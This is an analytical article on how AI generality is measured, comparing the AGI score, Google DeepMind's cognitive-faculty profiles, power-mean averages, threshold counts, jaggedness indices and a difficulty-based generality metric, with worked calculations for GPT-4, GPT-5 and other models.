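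A language model fails such tests because its knowledge is in its parameters, which developers normally don't change after training. Anything a user tells it goes into the context window, the text the model can use when it writes its next words, and is lost when the session ends. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described the models of February 2026 as "kind of frozen and put out into the world", as reported in Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026).

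Developers can work around the problem with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". One is to put everything the system might need, such as all the code for a program, into a very long context window, which uses working memory in place of storage. They argue that this is expensive, overloads the model's attention, and won't work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Another is to let the system search a database before it answers. This reduces hallucinations, but they think it hides the model's unreliable access to what it learned in training and its lack of any memory of its own experiences. They fear that people who mistake these workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

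A workaround for missing long-term memory may deserve some credit. People use diaries and address books, and a chatbot that saved notes after each session and read them at the start of the next could probably recall a phone number or a preference about emails. The rule against external tools seems meant to exclude this, but Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a module that continually adjusted the model's parameters would qualify as long-term memory. Their best argument is the practical one about long tasks. A new colleague who has to reread all their notes each morning can manage for a week, but after a year the rereading would take all day. A score of zero would be hard to defend if a future note-taking system could handle a year of work.

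### What the AGI score leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. A system must still be able to move a pointer, but it can use a virtual mouse. They also exclude economically valuable specialist know-how, so a system could score 100 and still be unable to do a tax accountant's job. They cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated AGI as a system that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. They use the term "replacement AI" for an AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, which, unlike AGI, would have to do physical work.

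The example questions are all in English, and some assume an American education or a taste for particular films and video games. Three points are for generating images and short videos, which most people could only do with tools. Hendrycks and colleagues justify this as a stand-in for the ability to imagine things, but it is a loose one, since someone may picture a horse with eight legs well and be unable to draw it.

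In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. In August 2026, their project's web page still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the table above covers only models from 2023 and 2025. How 2026 models would do on the same tests is unknown.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into eight basic faculties and two composite ones. The basic faculties are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking and the ability to monitor and control it. Executive functions include planning, holding back impulses, and switching between ways of thinking. The composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others. Burnell and colleagues expect a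 system with a serious weakness in any of these ten faculties to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

The proposed evaluation of a system has three stages. First, the system does a broad range of tasks in each faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities, vary in format and difficulty, and include some that are easy for people but hard for AI. They should be *held out*, meaning that the developers have never seen them, and an independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. Second, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions, worked examples, response format and access to tools. Third, the investigators calculate the percentage of these people whom the system outperforms in each faculty. The ten percentages form the system's profile.

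Percentiles are based on how actual people perform, which the pass marks in the AGI score often aren't, but estimating a percentile accurately takes a large sample. If a system would outperform half the population, its percentile in a random sample of n people has a standard error of 100 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), which is 2.5 points for a sample of 400. Whether a system is in the 99th percentile of a sample that size depends on how it compares with only the best four people. Burnell and colleagues considered the stronger test of whether a system matches the best person in the sample, but they point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

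Easy tasks cause a different problem. If 95 per cent of people get full marks on a test, a system that also gets full marks outperforms only 5 per cent of them, and one that makes a single mistake may do no better. Combining easy tasks with hard ones helps, but the percentile for the faculty then depends on how the investigators combine them. Burnell and colleagues mention two options, a simple aggregate and item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a person's ability from their answers to questions of differing difficulty. They don't need to weight the faculties because they don't add them up, but they still have to weight the tasks within each faculty, and perception alone ranges from detecting edges to understanding a video.

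### Results since March 2026

The paper shows profiles of three hypothetical systems, compared with hypothetical human scores. One system has clear weaknesses, one scores above the human median in every faculty, and one scores above the best person in the sample in every faculty. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests do not yet exist for much of their list, and that many existing tests are public, so models may have seen the answers in training.

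To fill the gaps, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design tests for the five faculties where the shortage was worst: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

GAUGE, a test of metacognition, won one of the four grand prizes, according to Eros Innovation's press release *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026). Its designers asked eight models questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and checked both how accurately the models judged their own confidence and whether they declined to answer when unsure. The two are worth measuring separately because a model can express doubt and then answer anyway. The release mentions no human participants and gives no scores. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning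 a DeepMind hackathon)*, another winner, zxsimon, describes entering tests of metacognition and executive functions with a partner and winning a prize for the executive functions test.

The contest has produced tests, but a profile also needs a human sample and coverage of all ten faculties. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a profile for any real system. Its next public benchmark, in November 2026, tested reliability instead. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes 544 prompts that check whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time, instead of just once. Reliability may also matter for profiles, since a system that is right nine times in ten on questions that people never get wrong would have a very low percentile on them.

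### How the two lists differ

| Ability | In the AGI score | In DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A domain | Not a faculty, but measured alongside all of them |
| Learning | Mostly within long-term memory storage | A faculty |
| Attention | Within reasoning and working memory | A faculty |
| Metacognition | No domain; the hallucination test comes closest | A faculty |
| Planning and flexibility | Two points within reasoning | Within executive functions |
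| Social cognition | Two points for understanding others' beliefs, and parts of other tests | A faculty |
| Memory | Three domains | One faculty |
| Vision and hearing | Two domains | Within perception |
| Mathematics | A domain | Within memory and problem solving |

Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of abilities because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still want to measure it, since a self-driving car has to notice a hazard in time, and a program that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Measuring speed separately seems better, because if it counted as a domain of intelligence, moving a model to faster chips would make it more intelligent even though it gave the same answers.

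Of the differences between the two frameworks, the treatment of learning and memory affects GPT-5's profile most. DeepMind's memory faculty includes both knowledge of the world, at which GPT-5 is excellent, and memory for events, at which it is poor. Learning is a separate faculty that includes learning from instruction, some of which a model can do within a session. Burnell and colleagues classify being able to recall old facts but not update them as a learning problem, and taking in a new fact but later losing it as a memory problem. The AGI score counts both under storage. A model that scores zero on storage might well score above zero on all ten of DeepMind's faculties, because each faculty the deficit affects also includes things the model can do.

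GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, none of which is a separate faculty in DeepMind's list. Attention and metacognition have almost no points of their own in the AGI score, so a weakness in either could easily go unnoticed. The two lists group GPT-5's successes and failures differently without either being wrong, but a profile can hide a gap if its grouping averages weak results with stronger ones.

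The groups also disagree about whether to test systems with their tools. Burnell and colleagues measure what a system can do, not how it does it, so they would test the whole product with its built-in tools and give people the same tools. They admit that this leads to awkward results. A model seems to become more intelligent when someone attaches better software to it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. And if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this last problem by disabling tools in most of their memory tests, but the system they grade is then less capable than the one people use.

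### Do equal weights matter?

Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain a weight of 10 per cent to reward breadth, and because they don't know which abilities matter most in an AI system. They say other weights could be reasonable. Abilities within a domain can have different weights. In auditory processing, for example, transcribing speech is worth four points and judging music is worth one.

Suppose someone wants an assistant for office work done mainly in text. They might give a weight of 20 per cent each to general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and divide the remaining 40 per cent equally among the other seven domains. GPT-5's scores add up to 290 in those three domains and 280 in the other seven, so its new total is 0.2 × 290 + (0.4 / 7) × 280 = 58 + 16 = 74. By the same calculation, GPT-4 gets 41.

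Changing the weights doesn't change the ranking, because GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain. It doesn't change what counts as AGI either, since a system with full marks in every domain scores 100 whatever the weights, and any other system scores less. But it does change the apparent distance that remains, which is 43 points with equal weights and 26 with the office worker's, and people are likely to quote this figure. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025) would reach 100 in early 2029 with equal weights, but in the summer of 2027 with the office worker's. Neither date is reliable, because storage, retrieval and speed did not improve at all between the two models, and a line through any of those three scores alone would never reach 100.

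Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest part. Adding up points doesn't fit this comparison, because excellent mathematics can then make up for a missing memory. They acknowledge that a system could score 90 in total with zero for storage, and that it would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

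## How can generality be calculated from uneven scores?

Ten scores are hard to take in at a glance, so most readers of a profile will also want a single figure. The AGI score is one, but it measures only the level of a profile. Several researchers have proposed formulas that also depend on how uneven the scores are, and the published profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5 are a good test of these formulas. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability and higher on some, so a formula for generality that ranks GPT-4 higher is flawed.

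### Measures of spread

If generality meant a low standard deviation across domain scores, a system would count as less general whenever it improved in a domain where it already scored above its own mean. GPT-4 would also count as more general than GPT-5, because GPT-5's scores have a higher standard deviation.

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which falls from 0.99 for GPT-4 to 0.55 for GPT-5. By this measure GPT-5 is less uneven than GPT-4, the opposite of the result from the standard deviation alone. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, uses a measure of this kind to describe how unevenly a model performs across 22 dimensions. The coefficient stays the same if every score doubles, so it can compare the shapes of strong and weak profiles, and small imbalances add little to a strong model's result. *ReLE* presents it as a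 diagnostic measure and mentions several alternatives, including the gap between the best and worst scores and the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. These measures give different results for whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 is more uneven.

| Measure of spread | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | More even model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst score | 80 | 100 | GPT-4 |
| Standard deviation | 26.9 | 31.3 | GPT-4 |
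| Coefficient of variation | 0.99 | 0.55 | GPT-5 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.54 | 0.31 | GPT-5 |
| Coefficient of variation of the points missed | 0.37 | 0.73 | GPT-4 |

The last row uses the points each model missed instead of the points it earned. GPT-4 missed 73 per domain on average and GPT-5 missed 43, while the standard deviations are unchanged, so GPT-4 looks more even again. Neither way of counting seems better than the other, since "90 per cent correct" and "10 per cent wrong" describe the same result.

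Even when it is calculated from points earned, the coefficient of variation can get worse when a system improves in one domain and declines in none. For GPT-5, this happens if it improves in any domain where it scores above about 74. If it had scored 100 in general knowledge instead of 90, its coefficient would have risen from 0.549 to 0.560.

Every measure of pure spread has this problem. A perfectly flat profile gets the best possible value, so raising one of its scores can only make the value worse. That is why agent D looked less even than agent A despite dominating it. Spread is worth reporting alongside the level, but it can't define generality by itself unless we accept that a system can become less general by learning something.

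### Averages that count weaknesses more heavily

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten domains of the AGI score but changes how they are averaged. He objects to the compensability of the ordinary mean, that is, to letting high scores make up for low ones. In his view, general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", or adequate competence in every essential domain. He replaces the ordinary mean with a family of averages called power means:

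M_p = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and the exponent p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so Fourati uses its limit as p approaches 0, which is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

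Agent A's power mean is 60 for every value of p, because all its scores are 60. Agent B, which scores 100, 100, 20 and 20, has a power mean of 60 at p = 1, 45 at p = 0 and 33 at p = −1. Unlike a measure of spread, a power mean never falls when a score rises, so no value of p ranks GPT-4 above GPT-5 or A above D.

Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. He uses the earlier version of GPT-5's profile, which has a total of 58.

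| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Nearly all of GPT-5's score of 24 comes from positive values of p. Its average is about 46 for p between 0 and 1, and about 1 for p between −1 and 0. Extending the range down to −2 would lower the score from 24 to 16, because the extra values of p would add almost nothing. Fourati considers −1 to 1 a moderate range that avoids both extremes, which is reasonable, but there is no reason based on intelligence itself to use those exact limits.

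### The trouble with zero

A zero in one domain makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, however high the other scores are. GPT-5 scores zero in memory storage. Fourati replaces any zero with one millionth (10⁻⁶) to keep these means above zero.

GPT-5's score of 16 at p = 0 depends on this floor. A geometric mean of ten scores is proportional to the tenth root of each score, so a floor a thousand times larger multiplies the result by 1,000^(1/10), or almost exactly 2, and raises GPT-5's score to 31. A floor of one point out of 100 raises it to 39. The result also depends on the scale. Fourati's formula uses scores from 0 to 100, and a floor of 10⁻⁶ on that scale would give about 10. It gives 16 only if the scores run from 0 to 1.

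Averaging over p reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it. GPT-5's overall score of 24 rises to 29 if the floor is a thousand times larger, and to 36 if the floor is one point out of 100. Fourati suggests that the floor can represent the smallest competence a test can detect. But each domain of the AGI score is worth only ten points, so a zero may just mean that GPT-5 didn't earn the first point. If so, the smallest detectable competence is closer to 10 out of 100 than to a millionth.

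Fourati also considers an imaginary successor, labelled "GPT-6?", which is GPT-5 with its memory storage score raised from zero to 30. The ordinary mean rises by only three points, from 58 to 61, but the average over p more than doubles, to about 55. A system with zero for storage and full marks in the other nine domains would get only 38 on the average over p. A deaf person with full marks in everything except hearing would also get 38, and would rank below an agent that scored 40 in all ten domains. I doubt anyone would call that agent more generally intelligent than the deaf person.

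Fourati bases his case for stricter averages on evidence that abilities depend on one another. For example, weak working memory can limit reasoning in people. He shares Hendrycks and colleagues' view that the weakest part can limit the whole. He also cites the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations between ability tests, but this is weaker support because the correlations don't show that a low score on one test prevents success on another. A missing ability limits only the tasks that require it, whereas a power mean treats all ten domains as equally indispensable.

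### Does agreement with other tests support the measure?

Fourati compares his results with scores on two difficult benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a later and harder set of abstract puzzles in the ARC-AGI series, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 per cent. Both scores are closer to GPT-5's average over p, 24, than to its ordinary mean, 58. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, GPT-4 scored about 6 per cent, close to its average over p of 7. He takes this as evidence that the average over p captures competence across domains better than the ordinary mean does.

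This is weak evidence. He compares each model with a different benchmark, so there are only two matches, and a model's percentage depends on how hard the designers made the benchmark. Scores on an easier set of puzzles would have matched the ordinary mean instead. The scores also change quickly. In the results that Fourati reproduces, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 31.1, and scores continued to rise fast in 2026. But with Fourati's floor, a system with a zero for memory storage can't get more than 38 on his measure, even if it solves every puzzle, so the two scores will no longer agree once such a system gets well above 38 on ARC-AGI-2.

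### Hard tests and small subdivisions

Averages that emphasize low scores are also very sensitive to how investigators divide up the domains. GPT-4 got full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary mean for the domain is 80%, but Fourati calculates a geometric mean of 6.3%, which is the fifth root of the floor he substitutes for zero. By the same method, GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning falls to 19% if the parts have their AGI score weights, and to 5% if they have equal weights.

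Fourati concludes that even 24 is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence, but I think these figures show a problem with the method instead. If we keep dividing domains into smaller parts, everyone will eventually score zero on something, and a strict average will put every person and every machine near zero.

He also applies his measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks, on which Gemini 3 Pro scores highest, with an average over p of 67 per cent. None of the four models he compares has a zero on any of these benchmarks, so the floor has no effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a higher ordinary mean than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 compared with 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (40 compared with 42). One benchmark, which tests how well a model understands what is on a computer screen, causes the reversal. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 on it and Claude scored 36.2, which is useful to know for someone who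 needs a model to operate a computer.

The geometric mean is less helpful when a low score comes from a very hard test. On a set of difficult math contest problems, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0 and Claude 1.6. This difference affects the mean as much as the difference between 50 and 80 on another benchmark, because only the ratio matters. Yet hardly anyone would say that failing those problems shows a gap in either model's abilities.

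### Thresholds and counts

Another approach is to set a pass mark and count the domains in which a system reaches it. Morris and colleagues' "Levels of AGI" rates a system by the minimum performance it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. "Competent AGI" requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, and "Exceptional" (originally "Virtuoso") the 99th. A system may do much better than its level on some tasks. In 2023, Morris and colleagues gave ChatGPT the lowest level, although they judged that such models were already Competent at short essays and simple coding.

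A system's level depends on how many domains count as "most". If six out of ten are enough, the sixth-highest score determines the level, and that score is 20 for GPT-4 and 40 for GPT-5. If eight are needed, the eighth-highest score determines it, and that is 0 for GPT-4 and 40 for GPT-5. These figures only illustrate the rule, because the AGI score doesn't use percentiles. Whatever the threshold, the rule ignores how low the remaining scores are, so a system could reach a high level without any long-term memory.

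Burnell and colleagues' profiles, by contrast, single out systems that are above the human median, or in the 99th percentile, in all ten faculties. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* likewise requires an agent to pass a threshold in every family of tests, and also limits how much the agent's performance may drop when someone alters the tests. Under these rules, a strength can't compensate for a weakness, so they work like a power mean with p at minus infinity. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, each family can have its own threshold at each level. An easy threshold for memory and a hard one for reasoning would in effect make reasoning count for more, so setting thresholds raises the same problem as setting weights.

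One could also avoid choosing a threshold and report the number of domains above several of them.

| Domains scoring at least | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

A count of the domains that clear a threshold never falls when a system improves, and unlike a power mean, it doesn't need a floor for zeros. But averaging the share of domains cleared over all thresholds between 0 and 100 gives the ordinary mean again, which is 27 per cent for GPT-4 and 57 per cent for GPT-5. This is because a domain with a score of 70 clears 70 per cent of those thresholds.

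Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use verbal grades instead of numerical thresholds. Generality is one of four properties in their description of AI agents, along with autonomy, the power to affect an environment, and the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue. Apart from a null grade for systems that can't do anything, it has five grades:

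| Grade | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several different domains | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in most human cognitive domains | – |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | – |

These grades separate AlphaGo from a chatbot well, which matters for regulation because a narrow system's failures are less likely to spread across several sectors. They are too coarse for comparing chatbots. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get G.3, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude higher on the other three properties. That grade also covers systems that work in anywhere from a handful of domains to almost half of them.

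To move up to G.4, a system must "successfully operate" in a majority of domains, which again requires a pass mark. If we treat the AGI score's ten domains as all the domains there are, GPT-5 passes five at a mark of 50, which keeps it at G.3, and eight at a mark of 40, which moves it up to G.4.

### Jaggedness relative to people

The measures so far treat a profile as perfectly even when all its scores are equal, but a score of 50 may be excellent on one test and very poor on another. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) instead measures unevenness relative to people. It counts a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the usual human pattern, even if its raw scores vary a lot.

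One method starts by converting each score to a z-score, z = (x − μ) / σ, where x is the model's score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of people's scores on the same test. A z-score of 2 means the model scored two standard deviations above the average person in the reference group. The method then clips the z-scores at limits such as −3 and 3, so that one vastly superhuman ability doesn't have too much effect on the result. The clipped scores form the "jaggedness profile", and their standard deviation is the "jaggedness index", J.

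The worked example uses only two tests, a mathematics contest called AIME and the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. People average 6.24 on AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and 64.2 per cent on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8.

| Model | AIME score | z | ARC-AGI-1 score | z | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
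| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tests, J is half the difference between the z-scores. J fell by about 0.6 from one model to the next because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles than on the contest. Morris, Altman and colleagues describe this as the model becoming smoother.

Part of the change comes from the tests. AIME has only 15 questions, so the highest possible z-score on it is 2.50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to that. A model with full marks on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57. Its J would be 0.47, so it would count as jagged despite making no mistakes.

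J is a standard deviation, so it also has the flaw described earlier. If Gemini 3 Pro got full marks on AIME and its puzzle score stayed the same, its J would rise from 0.91 to about 1.01. This matters less here because Morris, Altman and colleagues don't use J to measure generality. They describe generality as a "floor" of ability, with spikes above it, and suggest tracking both. For example, a system with a low floor may still be dangerous if one of its spikes is in cyberattacks. They give a formula for jaggedness but not for the floor. The word "floor" suggests the lowest score, which is stricter than the earlier rule about most tasks.

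The result depends on the human baseline. The mathematics scores are relative to AIME entrants, who are unusually good at mathematics and whom Morris, Altman and colleagues call experts, whereas the puzzle scores are relative to a more ordinary group. If they had compared the models with average adults on AIME too, both z-scores in mathematics would probably have reached the limit of 3, and the indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3 instead of 1.50 and 0.91.

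An index of zero is also an odd standard for a person, because no individual is equally good at everything, which is why Morris, Altman and colleagues compare models with groups. If scores on two tests correlate at 0.5 among people, the difference between a person's two z-scores has a standard deviation of 1, so a typical individual would have a J of about 0.5. By that standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about three times as jagged as an ordinary person on these two tests, and Gemini 3 Pro was nearly twice as jagged.

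The example only illustrates the method, since two tests are far too few for conclusions about either model. A proper profile would need an agreed list of abilities. Morris, Altman and colleagues consider basing it on cognitive abilities, practical skills, or the tasks people use AI for. Cognitive abilities give a manageable list of ten to twenty, while one European classification has about 14,000 practical skills. They also distinguish the jaggedness that benchmarks reveal from the jaggedness that users perceive. The two can differ because some users write poor prompts, or because a benchmark doesn't resemble real tasks.

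### Unevenness inside a domain

All these formulas start from one score per domain or test, so they miss any unevenness within it. To estimate how much they could miss, suppose that each of GPT-5's domain scores is the percentage of pass-or-fail tasks it passes. Its overall pass rate is then 0.57, and the variance of its results over all tasks is 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.245. Differences between the domains account for 0.098 of this, or 40 per cent, which is the square of the domain scores' standard deviation of 0.313. The other 60 per cent comes from differences within the domains.

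Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives an economist's account of this hidden part. He begins with a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long, and the long ones are dangerous. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20 per cent of the distance on short spans and 80 per cent on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

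In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the correct answers at points scattered randomly along it, with an average of λ points per unit of length. The correct answer changes along the line as a random walk, so knowing it at one point is less help in predicting it at points further away. Between two known points, the AI's best guess lies on the straight line that joins the two answers. At a distance d into a gap of length X, the expected squared error is d(X − d)/X. This is zero at a known point, X/4 in the middle of the gap, and X/6 on average.

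The average gap is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, so the gap around it has an average length of 2/λ. Users therefore experience an expected error of 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) that an evaluation would find if it gave every gap equal weight. A benchmark that sampled tasks as users encounter them would get the average right, but it wouldn't show where the errors were.

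Gans uses the model to explain why AI systems still fail in surprising places as they improve. Doubling the number of pylons under the bridge cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but a walker still covers 80 per cent of the distance on the longer ones. In the full model, the coefficient of variation of the gaps is 1 whatever the value of λ. More knowledge reduces all the errors but leaves their relative unevenness unchanged.

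That result depends on new knowledge arriving at random. If the builders put both extra pylons for each 10 metres under the 8-metre span, the walker would experience an average span of about 2.5 metres, compared with 3.4 metres if they halved every span. Developers do something similar when they look for a model's weak spots and collect data on them. Gans treats this kind of improvement, which he calls regularity, separately from scale.

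He also calculates the value of knowing where the gaps are. A user who can't see them has to rely on the AI for every task or for none. Suppose that the errors are just large enough for such a user to break even. Someone who could see the expected error of each answer, and did the risky tasks another way, would gain about a third of what an error-free AI would be worth to them. Two models with the same score in a domain can thus differ greatly in value if users can predict which tasks one of them will fail but can't do so for the other.

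## Should generality be measured by difficulty instead of by domain?

A power mean treats every low score as a weakness, even on problems that nearly everyone fails. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) avoid this by measuring how an agent's success changes as tasks get harder, instead of how it differs between domains. They call an agent fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low. Hernández-Orallo (2018) had sketched the idea in a set of notes, *I.G*.

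### An even agent that misses a whole domain

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use an example to argue against measuring generality by evenness across tasks. Two agents, X and Y, take six tasks of four questions each, and both answer 15 of the 24 questions correctly. X scores 0.5 on three tasks and 0.75 on the other three. Y scores 1 on three tasks, 0.75 on one and 0 on two. The variance of the scores is 0.016 for X and 0.203 for Y, so X looks far more general by this measure.

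But the questions also differ in difficulty and subject. Y reliably answers the easy ones, but its success rate drops sharply as they get harder. X is about equally unreliable at every level of difficulty, and it fails every question in one of the four subjects. X's task scores don't show this because the questions it can't answer are spread across the tasks.

Using variance to measure generality assumes that tasks have comparable units, that the questions are grouped into the right domains, and that the tasks are equally difficult. If we regrouped these 24 questions by subject, X would have a zero. The assumption about difficulty is easy to overlook because test designers usually remove very easy and very hard questions, on which everyone gets the same result. Treating the 24 answers separately doesn't help, because both agents then have the same variance, 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234.

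### Capability, spread and generality

The alternative starts with a number h for the difficulty of each question. The fraction of questions at difficulty h that an agent gets right is ψ(h), and a plot of ψ(h) against h is the agent's *characteristic curve*. Its capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Since ψ is a fraction, Ψ has the same units as difficulty. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5.

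Agents with the same capability can have their successes in very different places. To measure this, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues weight each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫ hψ(h) dh

M/Ψ is the average difficulty of the agent's successes. If the agent solves everything up to Ψ and nothing beyond, this average is Ψ/2, the lowest possible for its capability. The quantity 2M/Ψ − Ψ is therefore zero for this agent and positive for every other agent with the same capability. Multiplying it by Ψ and taking the square root gives the spread, again in units of difficulty:

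S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/S. "Spread" here means spread over levels of difficulty, so it has nothing to do with domains.

If the curve never rises, we can suppose that the agent has a breaking point, which varies from question to question, and that it succeeds whenever the difficulty is below that point. Then ψ(h) is the probability that the breaking point is above h, Ψ is the average breaking point and S is its standard deviation. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this for normally distributed breaking points.

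The table shows five agents with a capability of 5 on questions with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| What the agent solves | M | S | Generality (1/S) | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing beyond | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| A share that falls steadily from 100% at 0 to 0% at 10 | 16.7 | 2.9 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Everything up to 6.67 in three of four equal domains, nothing in the fourth | 16.7 | 2.9 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
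| Half the questions at every difficulty | 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything from 5 to 10 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

For the agent that solves half the questions at every difficulty, Ψ = 0.5 × 10 = 5 and M = 0.5 × 50 = 25, so S = √(50 − 25) = 5.

The last column uses a version of generality that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rescale to run from −1 to 1, so that they can compare tests with different scales of difficulty. An agent whose success doesn't depend on difficulty gets zero. Let q be the highest difficulty on the test. Such an agent has a squared spread of Ψ(q − Ψ), and the largest possible squared spread is twice that. The normalised figure comes from where the agent's own squared spread falls relative to these two values. (The published formula takes the square root of a number that is negative for most agents, so the table takes the root of its size and keeps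 the sign.)

### What the measure gets right and wrong

On this measure, an agent doesn't lose generality by failing problems that are too hard for it. The measure also requires only one agent and a handful of questions, whereas factor analysis needs at least ten agents for every test. If two agents both have a spread of zero, the more capable one solves everything the other solves, so we can rank them without weights.

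There is also an argument that generality makes the best use of limited resources. If all tasks are equally likely and equally rewarded, an agent with limited brain tissue or computing power will succeed most often by covering the easy tasks, which use the fewest resources. An animal that can handle two undemanding situations should therefore do better than one that can handle only a third, harder one. Equal reward is a strong assumption, though, since people pay far more for a new drug than for a correct sum.

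The measure can't always identify a missing domain. In the table, the agent with no ability in one domain out of four has the same capability and spread as the agent that gets gradually worse as questions get harder. A low spread rules out large gaps among the questions on the test, but someone still has to decide how many questions to include from each domain. A system that can't see will lose very little if only one easy question in fifty involves vision, and it may look fully general if none does.

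Like the measures of evenness across domains, this one can fall when an agent improves. Suppose the agent in the first row learns to solve half the questions between 5 and 6. Its capability rises to 5.5, but its spread rises from 0 to 0.5, so its generality falls from infinity to 2. Small gains above an agent's capability always have this effect, while gains below it reduce the spread. Reporting capability alongside generality, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do, makes the drop less misleading.

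Scattered mistakes greatly lower an agent's measured generality. An agent that gets 95 per cent of questions right at every difficulty from 0 to 10 has a spread of about 2.2, so it counts as less general than one that solves every trivial question below difficulty 1 and nothing harder. Its normalised generality is zero, the same as for an agent that gets half right at every difficulty. If the testers add questions from 10 to 20 and it fails them all, its normalised generality rises to 0.98, although its abilities haven't changed. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend including questions easy enough for every agent to pass and hard enough for every agent to fail, which would prevent this rise but not the penalty for scattered mistakes.

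### Mazes, letters, pictures and smells

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to existing data on people, other animals and machines. The table shows some of their results.

| Subjects and test | What determines difficulty | Mean normalised generality | Its correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 496 people, mazes | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 48 people and 12 programs, letter series | Complexity of the series | 0.41 | 0.32 |
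| People, macaques and neural networks, object recognition | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
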